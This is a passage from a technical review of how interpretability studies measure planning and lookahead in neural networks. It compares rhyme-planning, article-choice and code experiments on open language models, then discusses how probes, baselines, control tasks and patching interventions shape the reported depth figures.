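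Three studies published in 2026 looked for the same kind of planning in many of the same open models. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions. Maar and colleagues conclude that this planning is universal, starting from models with one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even their largest model, Qwen3-14B, plans little when it completes a couplet. Ma and Rui conclude that only one of their 14 models, Gemma-3-27B, makes causal use of the rhyme information at the line break.

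### What counts as planning a rhyme

In the carrot couplet, the switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is evidence of forward planning, because an early representation determines the later word. The same representation also shapes the words leading up to the rhyming word, so the loss of "like a starving" is evidence of backward planning.

The three later studies test for these in different ways:

| Study | Intervention | Test of forward planning | Test of backward planning |
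|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Add a steering vector to one token at the end of the first line | The second line ends in the target rhyme | Without the first line, the rest of the second line still leads to the target rhyme more often than chance |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Weaken the features for the old rhyme and boost those for a new one, at the end of the first line | The second line ends in the new rhyme | Under steering, the new line leads to the new rhyme more often than the old line does |
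| Ma and Rui | Replace the activations on the last word or the newline with those from another first line | The second line ends in the other line's rhyme | None |

Maar and colleagues collected first lines ending in words from ten rhyme families, such as words that end in "-ight". For each pair of families, they built a steering vector by subtracting the average activations in 85 lines of one family from the average in 85 lines of the other. They added 1.5 times this vector to the activations at a single token and let the model write the second line. They tried every layer, with either the last word or the newline as the token, and kept the combination of layer and token with the largest intended effect.

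Ma and Rui used patching on five pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word. In one pair, a woman feels a sudden sense of "fright" or of "fear". After they patched activations from the "fear" line into the "fright" line, the model finished the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear". As a control, they patched in zeros or activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and the model almost never switched to rhyming with the other line.

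### Where the measurements agree

The last word of the first line influences the rhyme in nearly every model. When Maar and colleagues steered at the best position, most models reached the target rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. The clear exceptions were Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the base versions that have had no training to follow instructions. Ma and Rui found much the same with patching, except in the smallest Qwen3 models. The table gives the share of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched all layers at once:

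| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Gemma-3-27B is the only model in which patching the newline switches many lines. Patching the last word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the newline starts to work. Newline patching works best at layer 33, where it switches 63% of lines. The 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for the five pairs range from 40% to 90%. Five pairs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are enough to distinguish Gemma-3-27B from the other models, since no other model's interval at the newline exceeds 21%. When Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering vectors, which they estimated from far more lines, the newline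 rate in Gemma-3-27B rose to between 85% and 95%, while the largest Qwen3 and Llama models still showed almost no effect there.

Steering experiments by Maar and colleagues suggest the same thing. They found a pronounced newline effect only in Gemma-3-27B and in Gemma-2-9B, an older model that Ma and Rui didn't test.

Hanna and Ameisen's result for Qwen3-14B also fits. When they multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3 and those for a new rhyme by 7, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is lower than the 63% from patching, but Qwen3-14B rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. The 40% is also probably an underestimate, because their automatic rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them.

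So one paper uses "universal" and another uses "only" to describe nearly the same data. They differ because Maar and colleagues accept an effect at whichever position works best, usually the last word, while Ma and Rui require it at the newline.

### A depth of seven, or none

In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes on average eight tokens after the newline. The model produces the first of those tokens from the newline's activations, so the rhyme has an offset of about 7. The choice of test determines whether a model counts as having a lookahead depth of 7.

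One of their tests is a probe that predicts the rhyming word from the activations on the newline. They compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the first token of the second line. In all the Gemma-3 models the newline does better, by 11 percentage points at one billion parameters and 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama models with up to eight billion parameters, the gap could be zero, but in the largest model of each family it is clearly positive. Taking each test at face value gives these depths:

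| Test | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode the rhyme at the newline | About 7 | About 7 |
| Patching the newline changes the rhyme | None | About 7 |
| Patching the last word changes the rhyme | About 8 | About 9 |

The last row shows how arbitrary the count can be. Qwen3 treats the comma and newline after the first line as one token, whereas Gemma-3 treats them as two, so Gemma-3's rhyme is one step further ahead when counted from the last word.

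The probe's figure of 7 is also weaker than it looks. The comparison shows that the rhyme is easier to decode at the newline than one token later, but it doesn't show how well a probe could predict the rhyme from the first line alone. A probe that detects only the word "fright" could learn that "night" and "light" are common answers. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline may collect information about the rhyme word by attending to it, without any later computation using that information. A useful baseline would be a probe that receives only the last word of the first line.

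The figure of 7 from patching has a different problem. Ma and Rui's patching prompts already contain the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the intervention can change only the words after them. In the five patched completions they print, the rhyme comes two to five words after the first word the model generated, so the depth counted from that word is between 2 and 5.

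Causal depth concerns the present output, but these patching experiments count a success when the rhyme changes, several tokens later. A model could produce the same next word whichever rhyme the line would end on. Maar and colleagues give some evidence on this from Gemma-2-9B, where two attention heads account for most of the steering effect in the four couplets they analysed. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they make a significant difference only at certain positions, usually late in the line. A depth based on the present output would therefore probably be smaller than 7 for most of the line's opening words.

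### Looking back at the rhyme word

The last word of the first line is part of the input, so its influence on the rhyme is weak evidence of a plan. A model could write most of the second line without representing a rhyme, then attend to "fright" just before the final word and produce a word that rhymes with it. If an experimenter replaced the activations on "fright" with those for "fear", this model would write "appear" and pass the test without having represented the rhyme in advance. In the early layers, where patching the first line's last word generally works best, the intervention is almost the same as editing the prompt.

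Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models do something close to this. They traced which features lead to the rhyming word and found this sequence:

1. The model writes most of the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active.
3. These cause the model to attend to the end of the first line.
4. Features for the sound of the first line's last word, such as "-ayed", become active in the second line.
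5. The sound features raise the probability of words that rhyme, and the model produces one.

Interventions support this account. At the start of the second line, boosting the features for an approaching line end made the model produce a rhyme more than two words earlier than usual. On couplets that the models normally rhymed, suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line reduced rhyming accuracy to below 20% in all but the smallest model.

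An effect at the newline is better evidence because the newline itself doesn't determine the rhyme, so the model has to bring the information there. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads, three of which attend from the newline almost exclusively to the last word. Patching only the path through these five heads switched the rhyme in 57% of cases, close to the 63% from replacing everything on the newline. This shows where the model gets the information, but the model may only be copying the sound "-ight" one or two tokens forward, without having chosen the word "night" yet.

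The newline copy also seems to be optional. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens in Gemma-3-27B from attending to the newline, the last word or both, and the model rhymed poorly only when they blocked both. It can apparently use either source, so a strong effect from patching the newline doesn't mean the model depends on it.

The Haiku experiment avoids this ambiguity because it found features for particular words. The input fixes the sound of the rhyme but not whether the line ends in "rabbit" or "habit", so a representation of "rabbit" before the line begins contains information the model has added. The main steering and patching tests in the three later studies accept any word in the right rhyme family, and the first line already determines that family.

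### Do the words in between prepare for the rhyme?

Backward planning, where the coming rhyme affects the words before it, distinguishes the two kinds of model better than the position of the intervention does. If a model looks back only at the end of the line, a different rhyme shouldn't change the earlier words. In one couplet from Maar and colleagues, the first line ends in "wing", and Gemma-2-9B continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions diverge four words before the rhyme, which a search at the last word can't explain.

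To measure whether such changes help, Maar and colleagues delete the first line and the final word, then ask the same model to finish the rest. Given "Soaring above bathed in a golden", the model may well supply "light" without any instruction to rhyme. They compare how often the new ending belongs to the intended rhyme family with how often other families turn up by chance. Every model scored above chance. Steered lines led to the target rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes.

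Hanna and Ameisen got a mostly negative result from a different test. They took the model's second lines, written with and without steering towards a new rhyme, and removed the last word from each. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme again. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often from that line, but it did so about equally often from both. When they removed the steering, the model completed even the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

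These results are compatible because the model gets far more help in the second test. Steering still supplies the target sound, so the model may find a rhyme for almost any line and gain little from a well-prepared one. In the first test, the words of the line are the only clue. The first test measures whether the line hints at the rhyme, while the second measures whether the line makes the rhyme easier to reach. The first can detect smaller effects, but a line can hint at a rhyme even if the model didn't plan it.

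The subject of the poem could produce a hint without any plan. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, so the second line often will be too, and lines about darkness often end in "light". The chance rate doesn't account for this, because it comes from rhyme families that don't share the subject. Steering reduces the problem, since the first line then belongs to a different family, but the steering vector comes from lines that end in words like "light" and "night" and probably carries some of their meaning. A stronger control would be to have the model continue the same first lines in prose. If the prose also led to the rhyme, the hint would come from the subject.

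The larger Qwen3 models may do some backward planning over short distances. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for one specific upcoming word, such as "night", that were active before the model wrote "in the night". They tested these features by steering models during the continuation of children's stories. The models often produced the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes built a suitable phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". Only a few outputs met all the requirements, and the effect was sensitive to steering strength. At the start of "in the night", the planned word has offset 2, so this would be planning within a phrase rather than across a line.

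### "An" before "accountant"

English articles provide a cleaner test at a shorter distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave models one completed example, then an unfinished sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The article has offset 0 and the noun has offset 1, and the model needs some information about the noun to choose the article correctly. Unlike the sound of a rhyme, the noun doesn't appear in the input.

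The dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 need "a" and 105 need "an". The measure is recall, the share of cases needing a given article in which the model produces it. Recall of "a" is above 0.8 at every size, but this is not very informative because a model can score well by always choosing "a", the more common article in English. The Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters do this. Recall of "an" rises at four and eight billion parameters and exceeds 0.8 at 14 billion.

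The small models could work out the later word but failed to use it to choose the earlier one. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article, all the models wrote the intended noun in more than 60% of cases. In a similar task about numbers, small models calculated that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

To find out whether the larger models do use it, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that represent the noun while the model is still at "is". They counted a feature as relevant if it promotes the noun directly, or if the noun appears in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. They then ran several interventions:

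- **Ablation.** Where the model had chosen the right article, they set these features to zero. The probability of the right article fell, but only in cases that need "an".
- **Boosting.** Where the model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the features by five. The probability of "an" rose sharply where it was correct, including in the models with four and eight billion parameters. Cases that need "a" hardly changed.
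- **Random features.** They did the same to equally many randomly chosen active features. Ablation occasionally did some harm, but boosting didn't help.
- **Direct effects only.** They changed the noun features again but froze all the others, so that the noun features could act on the output only directly.

The last intervention tests whether the direction in the activations that represents "accountant" merely resembles the one that makes the model write "an", perhaps because the two words often occur together. If so, boosting "accountant" would raise the probability of "an" even if the model hadn't worked out which article the noun needs. With the other features frozen, ablation did much less harm, and boosting lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. Most of the effect therefore passes through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an".

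Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word, so that choosing "an" would only be starting to write it. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with the number task, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it states how many animals are left, since "is 1" is hard to see as a single word. Models with at least eight billion parameters always chose "is" correctly, and ablating or boosting the number features had similar effects to those in the article task.

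This evidence supports a causal depth of at least 1. It fits the definition better than the couplets do, because disrupting the representation of the word after next changes the next word. But this depth applies only where the common choice is wrong. When the correct word is "a" or "are", the model can default to it, and interventions on the later word make almost no difference. An average over the whole dataset would mostly reflect the 77% of descriptions that need "a".

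The planning also doesn't extend to every similar task. In Spanish, the model must choose between "el" and "la" before a noun such as "pulpo" (octopus). Recall of "la" never rose above 0.6, and interventions had little effect because few features for the noun were active. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 may be weaker in Spanish, and conclude that models learn to plan for one task at a time.

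### Articles in answers to questions

Maar and colleagues found an effect on articles in all 23 of their models, including those with only one billion parameters. They wrote questions whose answers are nouns with different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". They used these questions to build a steering vector for each pair of nouns, which they added at the end of the question. When they steered from an "an" noun towards an "a" noun, the models wrote the new noun more often, and wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before it.

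This seems to contradict the finding that the smallest Qwen3 models never write "an", but Maar and colleagues' experiment favours the smaller models. They kept questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and their prompt includes an example of each article, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". They also measure how far steering shifts the share of each article, and a model can show a shift while still often choosing the wrong article.

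The steering result is weaker evidence of planning than the feature experiments, because every pair combines a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a". The steering vector, which is the average difference between the two sets of questions, may therefore include "the answer starts with 'an'" as well as "the answer is an elephant". Adding the vector could then change the article independently of the noun. One check would be to steer between two nouns that take the same article, such as "elephant" and "owl". If the vector changes the noun but not the article, the article shift in the original pairs is more likely to come from the noun. Another check would be to freeze the intermediate features, as Hanna and Ameisen did.

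### A definition for any distance

The tests so far require a task where researchers know which later word to look for. Nainani and colleagues wrote a definition that should work for any text and any distance. Suppose the model is about to produce token $y_n$ and will later produce $y_m$, at offset $m-n$. A feature with direction $d$ in the activations counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria.

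The first is future-token encoding. Multiplying $d$ by the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn activations into token scores, must put $y_m$ among the $K$ highest-scoring tokens:

$$y_m \in \operatorname{top}_K(W_U d).$$

The second is precursor influence. The experimenter steers against the feature by subtracting a multiple of $d$ at an earlier position, then lets the model write the text again. The next token $y_n$ and at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear from the output. Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature promotes $y_m$ but affects it only just before the model produces it.

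This is stricter than the rhyme tests because the present output has to change. Cases where $y_m$ already appears in the prompt go in a "can't say" category, since the model might only be attending to the earlier copy. The influence of a first line's last word raises a similar doubt, although there the prompt contains the later word's sound rather than the word itself.

Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no group of features met both criteria. Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last step, alongside others that respond to its sound and to the idea of compulsion in "had to grab". This result comes from one prompt, but it resembles the late search for a rhyme in Qwen3.

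The same model sometimes met the definition when it wrote code. From a set of short Python problems, Nainani and colleagues took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned version solved. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no verdict on the other 36. In one planning case, the model has to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which has index 1 in Python. As the model produces a comma, a feature already promotes the "1" that comes eight tokens later. Suppressing the feature makes the model write a closing bracket instead of the comma, and the "1" never appears.

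An offset of 8 would be larger than most of the figures for rhymes, but this example doesn't show that the model had planned the "1". A closing bracket ends the instruction, leaving no place for the "1". Any intervention that turned the comma into a bracket would therefore meet all three conditions, even if it had nothing to do with the number. Comparing the intervention with an equally large change in an unrelated direction would help to rule this out, but the definition doesn't require it.

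Another case casts doubt on the first criterion. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the earliest feature that supposedly plans for a "2" in the formula is active in the first layer on the word "find" in the instructions. That word presumably comes before the name of the number to be found. A language model's activations on a token depend only on that token and the text before it, so this feature could not yet reflect which formula the problem needs. It may be a general feature that happens to promote "2" among other things. Nainani and colleagues report a related problem, that some features meet both criteria even though most of the tokens they promote are unrelated to the task.

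Nainani and colleagues also ran the base version of the model on the 24 classified problems. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. This could mean that instruction tuning improves planning, or only that the planning problems are harder. The base model's failure on the tetrahedral problem is more informative. The model had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula, and it wrote the wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct one. General damage to the activations is unlikely to explain this correction, though it could easily break a formula.

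## How the choice of probe changes the figure

Two teams can study the same activations and report different decodability depths because they trained different probes. A probe's accuracy depends on its form, input and target label, and the depth also depends on the baseline.

Another case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a network to play Sokoban and probed its activations for the moves it would make later. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and a second predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both can also predict "never".

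| | Jenner and colleagues | Bush and colleagues | Ma and Rui, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Bilinear | Linear | Linear |
| What the probe receives | All 64 squares, and the first move's target | One square, or a 3 × 3 patch | One token |
| Label | The best third move | What the network goes on to do | What the model goes on to write |
| Baseline | Same probe on a random network | Same probe on the raw board | Token frequencies |

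"Linear" and "bilinear" describe a probe's form, and probes of the same form can differ greatly in size. The one-square Sokoban probe has 160 adjustable numbers, and the chess probe for the target square has about 49,000. The text probe has hundreds of millions, one for every pairing of an activation with a token in the vocabulary. Jenner and colleagues report that changing the size of their probe made little difference to its accuracy, so their 92% doesn't depend on one particular size.

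A probe's input limits what it can work out by itself. A probe that reads only one Sokoban square can't trace a route across the board, so if it correctly predicts where a box will go, the network must have brought that information to the square. Extra input, such as the first move's target square in the chess probe or the real words in Pal and colleagues' trained prompts, lets a probe work out more by itself, but this isn't a problem if the baseline gets the same input.

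### Whose future the label describes

A probe's label can be the best third move, which a strong engine could supply without any access to Leela, or the third move that Leela itself goes on to play. The two labels differ only where Leela goes wrong. Those positions are especially informative because a probe that had learned to solve the puzzle would predict the right continuation, so one that correctly predicts Leela's mistakes is probably decoding something Leela computed. The puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used include none of these positions.

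A label based on behaviour may not refer to a fixed number of moves ahead. In Sokoban, the player may next step onto a square after one move or after thirty, so the probe's score doesn't measure how many moves ahead the network looks. To measure that, an experimenter would have to group the squares by how many moves later the player steps onto them and score the probe on each group separately.

In text, the label depends on how the model selects tokens. Ma and Rui always took the most probable token, so the prompt fully determined the continuation. If they had sampled tokens instead, the label would have depended partly on chance, and accuracy would probably have fallen faster with distance even with the same activations.

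### What each baseline removes

Token frequencies are the weakest of the three baselines. They ignore the input, so any clue the current word gives about later words counts as lookahead. The raw-board baseline is stricter in principle, but for a single Sokoban square it is also very weak, because the raw input shows only what stands on that square. The network's activations mix in information from neighbouring squares, as even an untrained network's would.

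When Bush and colleagues widened the probe's view from one square to nine, the baseline improved a lot, but the probe on the network's activations barely improved. They conclude that the network stores its plan for a square in the activations at that square's position. The comparison also shows that a baseline's score can rise quickly once its probe has enough input.

A random network is a better control for mixing because it has the same connections as the trained one. How close its score comes to the trained network's depends on the task. It gave only 15% for Leela's third move, but it nearly matched a trained network on parts of speech in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). There, a linear probe that labels each word as a noun, verb and so on scored 96.6% on the second layer of ELMo, an early language model, and 96.3% on an untrained network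 that received the same word representations.

### When the probe works out the future itself

Hewitt and Liang point out that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. In chess, for example, the probe could be a complete copy of Leela that receives the raw board. The probe could choose a move, update the board and choose again, and on the puzzles Leela solves it would nearly always find the third move. The raw board would then have a decodability depth of at least 2, even though all the lookahead happens in the probe.

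Ordinary text has no rules that fix the next word, so a small probe has less to calculate with. But a probe that was a copy of the language model could still reproduce the model's most probable continuation from the prompt alone, to any offset.

Real probes are much weaker than this, but a larger probe can still compute some of the prediction itself. The following invented numbers show how this affects a depth figure. Two probes predict a network's future steps, and the baseline for each is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the raw input.

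| Offset | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 90 | 80 | 62 | 45 | 30 | 20 | 14 |
| Its baseline | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Larger probe | 92 | 85 | 72 | 58 | 45 | 36 | 30 |
| Its baseline | 15 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 24 | 28 |

If we require a margin of 10 points over the baseline, the linear probe gives a depth of 5, because it beats its baseline by 18 points at offset 5 but by only 8 at offset 6. The larger probe beats the linear probe's baseline by 18 points even at offset 7, which gives a depth of 7. It beats its own baseline by 12 points at offset 6 but by only 2 at offset 7, which gives a depth of 6.

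The seventh step therefore comes from using the wrong baseline, since the larger probe can predict it almost as well without the network's activations. The sixth step reflects a real difference between the probes, because the larger probe uses information in the activations that the linear probe can't.

Making the probe even larger would not keep raising the figure. A probe that could solve the whole task from the raw input would score about 100 with or without the network. The network would then give no lead at any offset, and would appear to have no lookahead.

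### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed wherever the word appears. "Run" might always be category 12, for example. Nothing in the language predicts these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

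$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{task}} - A_{\text{control}}.$$

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy. Bilinear probes, which Jenner and colleagues used, can also memorise. One scored 89.0% at predicting which words depend on which in a sentence and 82.4% on the control.

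Using control accuracy instead of a baseline could reverse the order of the two invented probes. If the linear probe scores 25 on a control task and the larger one scores 60, the same 10-point margin gives a depth of 4 for the linear probe and 3 for the larger one.

Look-ahead depths read from a curve corrected with this control would be hard to defend. Memorising a random label for the present word is equally hard at every offset, so subtracting the control accuracy lowers the whole curve by the same number of points, even at offsets where the probe's real accuracy doesn't come from memorising.

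Control tasks also fail to detect the most important problem in games, which is that a probe may calculate future moves itself instead of reading them from the network. The control's random labels follow no rules, so a probe that had learned to play chess would do badly on the control and well on the real task, and would therefore score as highly selective. Selectivity can reveal memorisation, but detecting a probe that calculates requires a baseline probe trained on the raw input.

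A control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with earlier states, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main results outperform this control.

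As a similar control for Leela, an experimenter could shuffle the third moves among puzzles whose first moves land on the same square, then retrain the probe. Any remaining accuracy would show how well the first move's square alone predicts the third move.

Giving each occurrence of a word its own random label would defeat the purpose of a control task. No probe could predict the labels in new text, so even one with an enormous memory would appear selective. Barez and colleagues define a control task more loosely, as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which does not rule this out.

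*Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses a trained prompt as its probe, which gets a language model to produce the labels. It scored 74.48% on a control task for parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The trained prompts that Pal and colleagues used on GPT-J are similar probes. They have few trained parameters of their own, but all of GPT-J's later layers help produce the answer, so it is hard to separate the probe from the network.

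### Counting the effort as well as the accuracy

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both at once by asking how many bits it would take to send someone the labels. The receiver already has the activations. In the version that is easiest to apply, the sender transmits the labels in blocks:

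1. Send the first block with no prediction. If the label is one of 64 squares, each costs $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits.
2. Sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to compress the next block. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until the labels run out.

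If there are $K$ possible labels, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ of the $n$ examples, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

where $x$ are the activations, $y$ the labels and $S$ the number of blocks. A probe that learns from few examples gives a short code. One that needs most of the data gives a long code, even if it ends up just as accurate.

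Comparing tasks by code length, the number of bits needed to send the labels, can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. On ELMo's word representations, before any context is added, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the control labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. Across ten probe settings on these representations, the control task had higher accuracy in eight, while the real task had the shorter code in all ten.

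To measure lookahead, an experimenter could compute the code length at each offset for the network's activations and for a baseline, then take the largest offset at which the activations shorten the code by more than a set number of bits per example. In the invented example, the larger probe's accuracy at the far offsets would probably count for less if it needed thousands of examples to learn the calculation. The measured depth should then depend less on probe size. The experimenter still has to choose a margin, in bits instead of points, and the code length doesn't include anything built into the probe before training, such as the rules of chess.

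### Information that a given probe can use

Ordinary information theory is poorly suited to measuring lookahead in games, because Leela's activations can't contain more information about the third move than the board does. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this kind of situation to an encrypted message. In principle the message contains all the information in the original text, but someone who can't break the code can use none of it.

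They therefore measure information relative to a set $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a label $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average error that any predictor in the set can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

Usable information is how much this falls when the predictor receives $X$ instead of nothing:

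$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Computation can increase usable information, but not ordinary information. Decrypting a message increases its usable information, and a chess network does the same when it computes where the rook will go.

On this view, a depth figure is incomplete without the set of probes behind it. The invented network has a depth of 5 for linear probes and 6 for the larger kind, and these figures don't conflict. The definition also suggests a better comparison with the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the information that one variable makes usable beyond another. With activations $Z$ and the raw board $W$, this is

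$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid W)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid W,Z).$$

Subtracting the accuracy of a probe trained on the board from that of a probe trained on the activations, as in the example, can understate the network's contribution, because the activations may have lost some useful detail of the board while adding something new. The experimenter could instead compare a probe trained on the board alone with one trained on the board and the activations together.

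### Information the network doesn't need

None of these measures shows that the network uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a chosen property could not help. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense carried no information about the answer.

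A probe could still decode tense from these networks about as well as from networks trained on mixed tenses. For one design, the scores were 82.79% and 82.93% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with. When the researchers replaced these with random ones, the scores fell to 63.07% and 63.75%, which were still above guessing and almost equal.

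They then built an artificial task with strings of letters and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of them. The letter was irrelevant to the correct answer, but a probe could detect it from the activations with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, so a larger network could appear to look further ahead just because it has the capacity to retain more of it.

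In lookahead research, the couplets show the same gap between what a probe finds at the line break and what most models use. A smaller probe or a stricter baseline wouldn't have revealed it.

### A simple probe or the best one

Researchers disagree about whether to limit the probe at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for using the most accurate probe available. If probing is meant to measure how much information activations $R$ contain about a label $T$, any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

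$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the probe receives any input, and $H_q(T\mid R)$ is the probe's average error. A better probe has a lower error and gives a tighter bound, while a weak probe can only underestimate the information about the label in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the worry that a probe has "just learned the task" rests on a false dichotomy.

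A network's activations never contain more information than its input. In chess, a perfect probe would therefore measure how far ahead the position determines the play. It would be a poor measure of lookahead, because the result would be the same for Leela and for an untrained network that preserved its input.

The argument for restricting a probe is that a network can only use information its own later layers can extract. The chess probe follows this principle closely, since it is modelled on a single attention head, L12H12. But the many layers after an early layer can together extract far more from its activations than a linear or bilinear probe can, so a restricted probe can miss information that the network goes on to use.

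The better choice of probe depends on the claim. A simple probe gives more convincing evidence that a network has made a future step available, because it is less able to compute the step itself. To show that a step is absent, the experimenter should use the strongest probe available. If linear probes fail to decode the eighth token of ordinary text, that is weaker evidence of absence than the same result from a large, well-trained probe would be.

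## How the choice of intervention changes the figure

In the running puzzle, an experimenter who wants to know whether Leela uses the rook move could overwrite the activations on h4, shift them in a chosen direction, or cut a single attention weight that reads from h4. These tests can give different causal depths for the same network and future move because each measures something different.

| Intervention | What a large effect shows | What it leaves open |
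|---|---|---|
| Patch corrupted activations into a clean run | The output needed something in the original activations | If the effect is small, whether a second copy made up for the loss |
| Patch clean activations into a corrupted run | The restored activations are enough to bring the output back | If the effect is small, whether they work only together with something still corrupted |
| Add a steering vector | A push in this direction can drive the output | Whether the network ordinarily uses this direction |
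| Set one attention weight to zero | The output depended on this route | Whether other routes carry the same information |

### Needed or sufficient

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how the two directions of patching differ, and the same reasoning applies to chess. Suppose Leela stored the rook move twice, on h4 and on the rook's starting square, d4, and either copy was enough to make it choose the knight move. Corrupting h4 alone would have no effect, because the copy on d4 would remain, so the measured causal depth would be 0. But restoring either copy on the corrupted board would bring back the knight move, giving a depth of 2.

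Suppose Leela's choice of the knight move depends on two facts, that the rook can reach h4 and that the black king can't escape. Corrupting either one makes the move less likely, so corruption gives a depth of 2. Restoring only one changes nothing while the other is still corrupted, so restoration gives a depth of 0.

Jenner and colleagues patched corrupted activations into clean runs, so their result for the third move shows that Leela's output depended on information stored at that square. If the same information is also stored elsewhere, their method would have understated the effect.

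Patching clean activations into a corrupted run has a different weakness. A late activation already contains the results of everything before it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron recognises the pair. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", although the head is just as essential. Likewise, restoring the activation at g6 near Leela's last layer would probably bring back the knight move but would show nothing about lookahead.

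Patching and ablation can also give different results. Patching changes an activation by the difference between its values on two inputs, while zero ablation removes its value entirely. If an activation is 10 on the clean board and 9 on the corrupted one, and the output depends on it with a weight of 1, patching changes the output by 1 and zeroing changes it by 10. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows, for a model of a single network block, that the size of neither effect limits the size of the other.

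The opponent's replies in chess may be a case like this, since the best reply is often the same on both boards. Replacing the activations on the reply's square with their average over many puzzles might reveal an effect that patching between two similar boards can't.

### What a log-odds reduction does to the move

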